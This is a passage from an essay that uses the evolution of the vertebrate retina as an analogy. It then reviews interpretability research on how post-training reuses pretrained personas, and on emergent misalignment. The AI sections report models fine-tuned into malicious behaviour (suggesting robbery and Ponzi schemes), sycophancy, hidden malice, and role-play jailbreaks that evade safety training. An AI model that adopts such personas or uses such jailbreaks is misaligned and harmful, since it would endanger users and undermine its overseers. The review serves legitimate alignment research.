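Some researchers go further and claim that the retina is inverted because this improves vision. In SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, Erez Ribak and Amichai Labin used a computer to model light passing through an array of Müller cells in a human retina. Light from the centre of the pupil went straight to the cones, while stray light from the sides leaked out and reached the rods. They conclude that the retina became inverted to sharpen vision and reduce the effect of scattered light. But their model contained only an inverted retina, so it shows how such a retina might make good use of its Müller cells and can't show that a retina facing the light would do worse.

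The evidence for secondary adaptation is stronger in the rods of nocturnal mammals, because experimenters have reversed a change in how DNA is arranged in the nucleus and measured the effect. In most cells, the densest DNA lies around the edge of the nucleus, but in mouse rods it gathers into clumps that merge into one in the centre as the animal matures. Mammals that returned to daytime life, including the ancestors of humans, went back to the usual arrangement.

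Subramanian and colleagues used mice whose rods made extra protein that ties dense DNA to the edge of the nucleus. In adult mice, each rod nucleus still had four or five clumps of this DNA. The altered retinas transmitted almost as much light as normal ones (72% against 74%) but scattered more of it sideways, which reduced the contrast of the image. A standard measure of optical quality was nearly twice as high in the normal retinas.

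To measure eyesight, the researchers showed the mice moving stripes and recorded whether they responded. In light as bright as an ordinary monitor, there was no significant difference between normal and altered mice. Normal mice had 18% better contrast sensitivity in light as dim as moonlight, and 27% better in light as dim as a starry night. (A figure legend in the same paper gives 22% and 29%.) The advantage was much larger near the limit of what mice can see. With fine stripes at high contrast, normal mice missed 11% of the stimuli, while altered mice missed 59%.

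To check whether the altered protein had harmed the mice's sight in some other way, Subramanian and colleagues raised the contrast on the screen just enough to make up for what the altered retinas lost. The altered mice then saw almost as well as normal ones. One reviewer of their paper called the overall gain "modest, but not negligible", and another thought the rearrangement might have evolved mainly for some other reason. Compact nuclei may also be easier to pack together, for example. But the experiment leaves little doubt that the arrangement helps mice see in the dark.

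The rearrangement helps because night vision requires many rods, and in an inverted retina their nuclei pile up in the path of the light. It reduces the harm without moving the nuclei out of the way, much as thicker fibres might speed up signals in a giraffe's laryngeal nerve without shortening the nerve. An octopus would not need it, because its nuclei are behind the light-sensitive ends. So even an excellent retina may contain features that make sense only because of its history.

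Nobody can yet say how much better a vertebrate would see if its retina faced the other way. Surgeons can compare the usual laryngeal nerve with the direct one that a few people have, but no vertebrate has a retina that faces the light. Octopus retinas do face the light. Tests suggest that the common octopus can distinguish at least 1.7 pairs of dark and light stripes per degree of its view, and two related species can distinguish 3.1–6.8. People with normal sight can distinguish about 30, with an eye only slightly larger. An inverted retina clearly doesn't prevent sharp vision, but human and octopus eyes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show which layout is better.

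In an eye as large as a human's, a designer starting from scratch would have good reason to put the nerve cells behind the photoreceptors. They would take up little extra space there, and light would not have to pass through them to reach the photoreceptors. But the designer would then need another way to keep the photoreceptors close to the tissue that recycles their pigment. In a very small eye, the inverted layout might be the better choice even for a designer starting from scratch.

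### Did the retina come from a single eye?

Development explains how the retina comes to face backwards, but not why vertebrates make their eyes out of brain tissue when other animals use skin. In 2026 George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson proposed in *Current Biology* that vertebrates do this because both retinas descend from a single light-sensitive organ on top of the head.

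Their main evidence is the types of cell in the retina. Animals have two main types of photoreceptor. Ciliary photoreceptors carry their pigment on an outgrowth of a cilium, a hair-like projection, while rhabdomeric ones carry it on tiny finger-like folds. Dolan reports that Kafetzis and his co-authors compared light-sensing cells in 36 major groups of animals. In most animals with a left and a right side, the paired eyes use rhabdomeric photoreceptors, while ciliary ones in the brain or on the midline of the head track day and night. Vertebrate rods and cones are ciliary, but the ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells that process their signals appear to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors, as Lamb also argued in 2009. The vertebrate retina thus combines two types of cell that are mostly found in separate places in other animals.

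Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, and Dolan describe the proposed history, which would explain the mixture. Around 560 to 600 million years ago, an ancestor of the vertebrates settled into a burrow on the sea floor and filtered food from the water. It no longer needed paired eyes for steering and lost them, but it kept a patch of light-sensitive cells on top of its head, which it used to sense the time of day and help keep its position. This patch already contained both types of photoreceptor. When its descendants began to swim again, cups that could sense the direction of light formed on either side of the patch. The cups later moved to the sides of the head and became the retinas. The part left in the middle became the pineal gland, which now releases the hormone melatonin at night.

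On this account, the retina and much of its wiring arose by co-option. The abstract of a preprint of the work, *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*, gives a central role to the bipolar cells, which connect the ciliary photoreceptors to the cells of rhabdomeric descent. It suggests that bipolar cells had two separate origins, one of them in a sensory cell that combined ciliary and rhabdomeric features.

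The pineal gland and the retina both grow out of the same part of the embryonic brain, the diencephalon, as *Horizontal cell connectivity in the anchovy retina* notes for the retina and *Evolution of Pineal Nonvisual Opsins in Lizards and the Tuatara* for the pineal gland and its relatives. The pineal gland still detects light directly in many fishes, but no longer does in mammals. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, has a third eye on top of its head with its own lens and retina. In 2019, *Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* suggested that the paired eyes might have arisen by co-opting the genes that build such an eye. In these third eyes, photoreceptors connect to ganglion cells without bipolar cells in between, which may have been the original arrangement.

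The University of Sussex, where Baden works, presented the idea as an established result, and Baden calls it a "discovery" in *Sussex research shows humans descended from one-eyed 'Cyclops'* (Sutton, 2026). Ars Technica's *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (2026) more cautiously calls the paper a "theoretical synthesis". The paper uses the cells of living animals to reconstruct an animal that nobody has found, and some of those cells have mixed features that make their ancestry hard to trace. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist at Berkeley who was not involved in the work, told Zimmer that "the jury is still out".

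However, *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* supports the view that bipolar cells evolved instead from a type of nerve cell already present in the common ancestor of squid, flies and vertebrates. Fossils of early vertebrates from 518 million years ago have a pair of eyes at the sides of the head and a second pair on top, all with lenses and retinas. Nilsson suggests that a whole-genome duplication may have produced the extra pair. The fossils show that eyes on top of the head could be elaborate, but they are too recent to show whether the side eyes originated there.

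A more direct test is to compare the cells of the pineal gland and the retina in many species. If the two organs share an origin, their cells should have deep molecular similarities. Baden and his colleagues have begun this comparison in zebrafish, and he expects that a few years of work could give a yes-or-no answer to the central claims. If the answer is no, why the retina develops from brain tissue would remain unexplained, but the way that tissue folds would still explain why the photoreceptors face backwards.

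## Does training reuse pretrained concepts when it shapes a model's goals?

The second premise is that post-training gives a model its goals by reusing concepts from pretraining instead of building new ones. Researchers can test this by looking inside both a chatbot and its base model, which developers often keep and sometimes publish. Biologists can't make the same comparison for the retina because the ancestral animal is gone, so they have to work out its ancestry from living animals.

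### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues put this premise at the centre of their persona selection model, published in February 2026. They argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They also argue that post-training then refines the model's idea of one of these, the assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

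The idea predates its name, and Marks and colleagues credit Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus's *Simulators* (2022), and *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They also list Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025).

In the more formal version that Marks and colleagues give, a base model spreads its bets over the kinds of character the assistant might be, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then counts as evidence. If *p* is a possible persona, and the example pairs an input *x* with an answer *y*, the update looks like Bayes' rule:

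P(*p* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*y* | *x*, *p*).

Suppose a base model assigns a polite assistant nine times the probability of a rude one, and a rude assistant is three times as likely as a polite one to give a certain curt answer. After training on one such answer, the polite assistant is only three times as likely as the rude one. After three such answers, the rude assistant is three times as likely as the polite one.

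Real training adjusts a network's weights, and nothing guarantees that it follows this rule. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that post-training only reweights characters, and they accept that it can also teach new skills, such as the special syntax Anthropic's models use to operate software tools. On their account, the model then learns that the assistant is someone who knows this syntax. New skills therefore don't count against the persona selection model, and testing it requires other evidence.

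### Why training might favour reuse

Marks and colleagues also give reasons to expect reuse. To predict text about all sorts of people, a base model needs machinery that can take almost any set of beliefs and aims and work out what a character who had them would do, and this machinery is easy to repurpose for an assistant. Post-training also suits it, because nearly all the data are conversations between a user and an assistant, and developers reward the kind of answer a knowledgeable, considerate person might give. The ability to simulate people would be much less useful if developers instead rewarded text that controlled the pistons of a robot arm.

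The argument ends with a comparison to the vertebrate forelimb, which evolution produced by reshaping an ancestral limb rather than growing an unrelated one beside it. The ancestral limb stands for the machinery that simulates personas, and the unrelated limb stands for a separate system for pursuing goals, learned from scratch in a network that already had one. Marks and colleagues expect deep learning, like evolution, to adapt what is already there, because this is a simple way to fit the new data.

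Reuse may have different causes in animals and networks, however. An animal has to survive while its limbs change, which makes it hard to evolve a second set. Training has no such constraint and can strengthen many of a network's connections at once. The evidence on how much post-training adds is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one group that found language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, and another that found small models seem to acquire real chess skill when fine-tuned on hard puzzles. We can't use the forelimb argument to determine how much reuse there is, though it is a good reason to look for it.

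### One dictionary for two models

One way to compare a base model with its descendant is to use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's internal activity. It rewrites each list of numbers *h* as a sum of dictionary entries:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *a* is the strength of that direction. For any piece of text, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions features, and many match a recognisable concept, such as sarcasm.

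Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that a dictionary made from the base version of Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, described the chat version almost as well as the chat version's own dictionary. We would expect a much worse fit if post-training had replaced the model's concepts. Each dictionary had about 131,000 entries. They replaced the chat model's activity at a middle layer with each dictionary's reconstruction of it and measured how well the model still predicted text. Its prediction error rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with its own dictionary and to 1.80 with the base model's, compared with 10.37 when the activity was set to zero. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

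The fit was less close by a stricter measure, with the base dictionary accounting for 61% of the variation in the chat model's activity and the chat model's own dictionary accounting for 69%. Kissane and colleagues also had to exclude a few extreme values, under 1% of the total, that neither dictionary could reconstruct in the other model. They could repair the mismatch by training the base dictionary further on the chat model's activity as it read 5 million pieces of ordinary text, compared with the 800 million needed to train a new dictionary.

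The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that success depends on the model and how developers fine-tune it. Even in Gemma, some individual features seemed to survive, although the dictionary as a whole did badly.

A dictionary covers everything that a model represents, including grammar and subject matter, so its survival is only weak evidence about goals. Features for states of mind are more relevant. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict becomes active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads stories about characters who face one. Marks and colleagues describe a similar feature in Claude Opus 4.5 for holding back one's true thoughts, which responds both to secretive characters and to the model's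 own failure to reveal something it knows. Other similar features respond to people in pretraining text being sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic (telling others what they want to hear), and strengthening them makes the assistant act the same way.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a more direct way to find a trait. They instruct a model to show the trait and, separately, to show its opposite. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to show what they should. The persona vector is the difference in the first model's average activity between the two sets of answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

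Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to a model's activity brought out the trait. Instructions and examples in a conversation moved the activity along the same vector, and so did fine-tuning on data that instilled the trait. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't build a new concept. Fine-tuning that moves the activity along the same vector as a prompt is therefore probably drawing on something the model already had. Chen and colleagues also broke the vector for evil down into finer dictionary features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to examples of each in pretraining text.

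But Chen and colleagues took their vectors from models that had already been through post-training, and post-training might have created the vectors. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue from a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

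Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherently. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion pieces of text, while the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. The early vectors formed long before anyone began turning the model into an assistant, but when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to the activity of the fully post-trained model, it showed more of the corresponding traits. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

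The vectors still changed a good deal during pretraining. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, while two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have one close to 0. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, so only about 9% of their squared length (0.3²) lay along the final direction. The early vectors were close enough to steer the finished model, but they were rough versions of the later ones.

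Post-training also changed how strongly the vectors worked. OLMo-3 first learned from sample answers, then from pairs in which one answer was better, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check. The impoliteness vector weakened at the first stage, probably because the sample answers were polite, while the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only at the second stage.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume", which goes further than their evidence. They show that steering along a direction from pretraining still affects the assistant, but not that post-training used this direction to shape the assistant. A stronger test would block the direction throughout post-training and check whether the assistant still acquired the corresponding trait.

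Models' representations of emotions also show both reuse and change. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotional content in the activity of base models as accurately as in the activity of post-trained ones. Post-training rearranged how the models represented emotions but did not create the representations. The rearrangement could be what Gould and Vrba call secondary adaptation.

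### The assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked where the assistant lies among the characters that a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the models' activity for each role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant was almost at the professional end.

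Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as a model's average activity when it acts as the default assistant minus its average across the other roles. Pushing a model along this axis changes who it presents itself as. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When they pushed it away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Prompts that use a role to get around safety training worked 65–89% of the time without a push. Pushing models towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers to these prompts.

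To test whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues first gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written in its various roles. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in much the same way when given their answers, but not that it would have written the same answers.

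They then took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activity of the base versions. The base models completed openings that don't mention AI, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". As they added more of the axis, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and more often described themselves as friendly or kind. Speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose became rarer. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

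Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI. This is probably the clearest case of co-option in the evidence so far, because a distinction that helped a base model predict how consultants and mystics talk now helps keep an assistant in character.

Yet the axis measures how much a model resembles its default assistant, not what the model is trying to do. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single direction can capture the whole persona. They tested no frontier models and none trained to reason at length.

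### Preferences as well as manner

Researchers usually judge persona vectors by having a second model score the first model's writing. A model could score highly for evil by adopting a villain's tone without pursuing different outcomes. Goals, as defined here, are about outcomes, so a model's choices are better evidence of its goals than its wording is.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let the models pick which to do. The pool of 6,000 tasks included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They then fitted a formula to predict this number from the model's internal activity *x* at the end of the task's text:

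predicted utility = *w*·*x* + *b*.

The direction *w* is the preference direction. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers left a topic out of the fitting and tested the formula on it.

The direction also controls Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activity over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As they changed its strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

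They had fitted this direction to the default assistant, but it also worked when they instructed Gemma to play other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. The sadist's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the direction recorded only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with the sadist's preferences. The actual correlation was weak but positive, at 0.24. Steering worked much better than prediction, raising the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95% across the six characters.

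Gilg and colleagues could also use the preference direction to make the sadist choose a harmless task over a harmful one, against Gemma's instructions about the character. This suggests that the direction doesn't simply make Gemma follow those instructions more closely. They also showed Gemma answers to harmful and harmless requests. Answers to harmless requests scored higher on the preference direction when Gemma was the assistant, and answers to harmful requests scored higher when it was the sadist. With a formula that used only a separate model's representation of the text, answers to harmless requests scored higher in both cases.

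The direction therefore seems to represent something like "worth doing, for whoever is speaking", with the character determining what that is. When Gilg and colleagues steered the model along it in open conversation, this made the sadist more sadistic but did not make the assistant evil. Such a direction is a better candidate for part of a goal than a tone of voice. The result also suggests that post-training could change what a model prefers without building a new mechanism for preferring things.

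The sharing is only partial. When Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each character, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, and each one's predictions were skewed toward the tastes of the character it came from. They argue that different directions can still capture the same information, and each direction predicted every other character's preferences better than the similarity between the two characters' tastes would suggest. But removing the assistant's direction from Gemma left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, so the model evidently has other ways to arrive at them.

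The results on Qwen are a more serious problem. The direction predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, yet in a small trial, steering with it shifted Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, instead of instructing it to act as one. The assistant's direction did not predict the sadist's choices (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's direction barely predicted the assistant's (0.05). In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, did share preference information with the default assistant.

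Gilg and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that smaller models represent different characters' preferences in a shared space, while larger ones have room to keep them apart. If so, results from Gemma may be a poor guide to the largest models. But Qwen also has a different design, which sends each piece of text through only some of the model's parts and may make steering less effective.

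These experiments used post-trained models, so they don't establish where the preference direction came from. It may have formed in pretraining, when the model had to predict the choices of many different characters. Or post-training may have created it for the assistant, and the model then reused it for other characters. Researchers could test between these explanations by checking whether the same direction predicts what characters choose in stories that a base model writes.

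### Looking where the light is

Most of this evidence could be biased, because reused concepts may be easier to find than new ones. Marks and colleagues warn of this bias and call it the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

This problem affects some methods more than others. A persona vector starts from a verbal description of a trait, so the method can't find a trait that nobody has described. Lu and colleagues drew up their roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, which had itself learned from human text. Dictionaries don't need traits to be named first, but even the one that Kissane and colleagues made for Mistral's chat model left 31% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. Nobody knows how much of that remainder post-training created, although researchers have found some features that appear only after post-training.

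Gilg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by starting from a model's choices, without deciding in advance which human concept might explain them. Their results are also the most mixed, so reuse has stronger support for the traits and characters that people can name than for the preferences that guide what a model does.

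## Why does a narrow lesson change a model's behaviour elsewhere?

If post-training reuses concepts from human text, the links between those concepts may affect what a model learns from a small set of examples. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues is the standard test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security hole the user hadn't asked for. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the resulting model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

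Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that secure code did not cause it either. The security holes alone can't explain the effect, because the insecure and educational sets both contained them and differed in why the assistant was writing such code.

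### Bad advice, rewards and other models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning it on insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

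Fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a sample answer, so they suspect the training drew on a representation of misbehaviour the model already had. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

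Models vary a great deal in how easily this happens. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, they scored the change as

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*),

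so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's immunity may have a technical cause, because the fine-tuning method could adjust the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Models that learned good answers to the same prompts barely changed.

In this comparison, the eight models fine-tuned on the original insecure-code dataset gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions at an average rate of 0.00, although they did become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. Emergent misalignment is therefore well established for bad advice, but the insecure-code result, which has the most informative control, is harder to reproduce in open models.

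### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for what changes inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, and measured how much stronger each feature was after fine-tuning on bad data. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most, added each one to the original model's activity, and kept the ten that did most to make it misaligned.

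The most powerful of the ten features responds to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and to chat messages that try to get round a model's rules by having it play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The growth of this one feature separated all the misaligned models in that comparison from all the aligned ones. It also gave early warning of misalignment, since in mixtures of good and bad examples the feature grew noticeably when 5% of the data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at between 25% and 75%.

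One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many personas, some of them nasty. A nasty persona makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, so training on those answers strengthens it, and the model then shows the persona's other behaviour too.

However, "nasty" covers several different things. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Malice may be only one of the model's explanations for a bad answer.

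The change is easy to reverse. A model misaligned by training on insecure code was almost back to normal after training on about 120 examples of secure code, with a misalignment score of 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%, though the original training had nothing to do with health. This would be surprising if the insecure code had given the model a new set of values, but less so if it had only made one existing persona more prominent than another.

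Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and asked what kind of text they come from. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they picked by hand caused misalignment when strengthened, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the effective features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The web documents are only a stand-in for the models' training text, which the developers have not published.

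Fine-tuning on such text hardly brought out the models' nasty personas, though it might be expected to if the personas came from that text. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable questions, but at most 4.6% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning had more effect when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. These made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for those inspired by random documents.

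Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant. If so, a web page about a villain would do this poorly, because the villain isn't answering a user. Alternatively, text written by a model may have some other property that matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this alternative in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They caused broad misalignment by training models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, as we would expect if models treat bad answers as a sign of bad character. But the popular answers also caused some misalignment, which is harder to explain this way.

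### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in the same way as the rest of post-training: each example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Nadaf calls this the inference account. In terms of Bayes' rule,

P(character | act) ∝ P(act | character) × P(character).

Suppose a model starts out 97% sure that the assistant is a careful programmer, with a 2% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that these characters write insecure code that nobody requested with probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.6. (All these numbers are invented.) The model then sees two examples of such code:

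| Character | Before | Chance of writing the code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 0.01 | 45% | 2% |
| Careless | 2% | 0.3 | 28% | 33% |
| Malicious | 1% | 0.6 | 28% | 65% |

For the malicious character, the calculation after two examples is 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0036. The careless character gets 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018, and the careful one gets 0.97 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0001. The total is about 0.0055, so the malicious character, which was the least likely at the start, now has a probability of about 65%. A model that predicts what this character would say will also give malicious answers about money or politics, although neither example mentioned them.

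Now suppose the user asked for insecure code to show to a class. All three characters would write it with about the same probability, say 0.9. Multiplying all three starting probabilities by 0.9² doesn't change their proportions, so the model still assigns a 97% probability to the assistant being careful. This would explain why the educational version of the dataset did so little harm.

The rule predicts the direction of the change better than its size. The same arithmetic would make the malicious character almost certain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o actually gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time, even on the selected questions. Perhaps a malicious character often behaves well, or perhaps training doesn't treat each example as separate evidence.

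### Inoculation prompting

If the inference account is right, a developer should be able to stop bad examples from changing a model's behaviour elsewhere by giving the model an innocent reason for them. Two groups tried this in October 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. They added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction after training.

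In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) started with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues then found that telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code or on examples of cheating on tasks. The models still learned to write insecure code or to cheat, but their broader behaviour changed much less. The instruction even worked for a dataset in which the assistant merely had odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also caused some misalignment. For insecure code, a more specific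 prompt saying that the model's code often had subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. They conclude that the educational requests in the original experiment were a form of inoculation.

In another experiment, a small Qwen model first learned two arbitrary associations: a character called Alice writes in capitals, and one called Bob speaks Spanish. It was then fine-tuned on Spanish answers in capitals. Beginning the training prompts with "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals. So an association a model learned earlier can determine what it learns from later examples, though not reliably.

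Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data, such as programs written only to pass a visible test and tutoring that always agreed with the user. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning generally made better inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. This fits the inference account, because the more an instruction would lead anyone to behave a certain way, the less that behaviour reveals about the character.

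Other details fit less well. One inoculation was an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective, although the two instructions mean nearly the same thing. With a Qwen base model, none of the instructions brought out any cheating beforehand, yet they still worked as inoculations.

Another, simpler explanation doesn't involve characters. Training changes a network more when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. An instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer more probable, so training on that answer changes the network less. Tan and colleagues describe the mechanism in similar terms, and it applies equally to capital letters and to malice. To distinguish the explanations, we need to know whether inoculation changes only how much a model learns or also what it learns. Nadaf compared the first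 training step under an inoculating prompt with the first step under a scrambled prompt of the same length. The inoculating prompt weakened the learning and also changed the direction of the step, which led less towards broad misalignment. But Nadaf did not continue the training to see whether this difference lasted.

Inoculation also doesn't fully remove broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out with some prompts, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes. They had not used this prompt in training and could not explain the result.

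### Breadth as a by-product

In what Nadaf calls the accumulation account, training adjusts whichever connections help with the narrow task, and some of those connections also affect unrelated answers. The broad misbehaviour is the cumulative side effect of many such adjustments, and it arises without the model inferring anything about the assistant.

*Follow the Gradient* summarises a related argument that a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better and is more stable than a tendency limited to one subject. A network that learns to misbehave only in its code must also learn an exception for everything else, which nothing in the training data rewards. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying the size of the training steps in several patterns. No run behaved much better elsewhere while learning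 the advice equally well. This suggests that the broad solution is easy to reach but doesn't explain why. A ready-made persona could be the reason.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to questions further from the training prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

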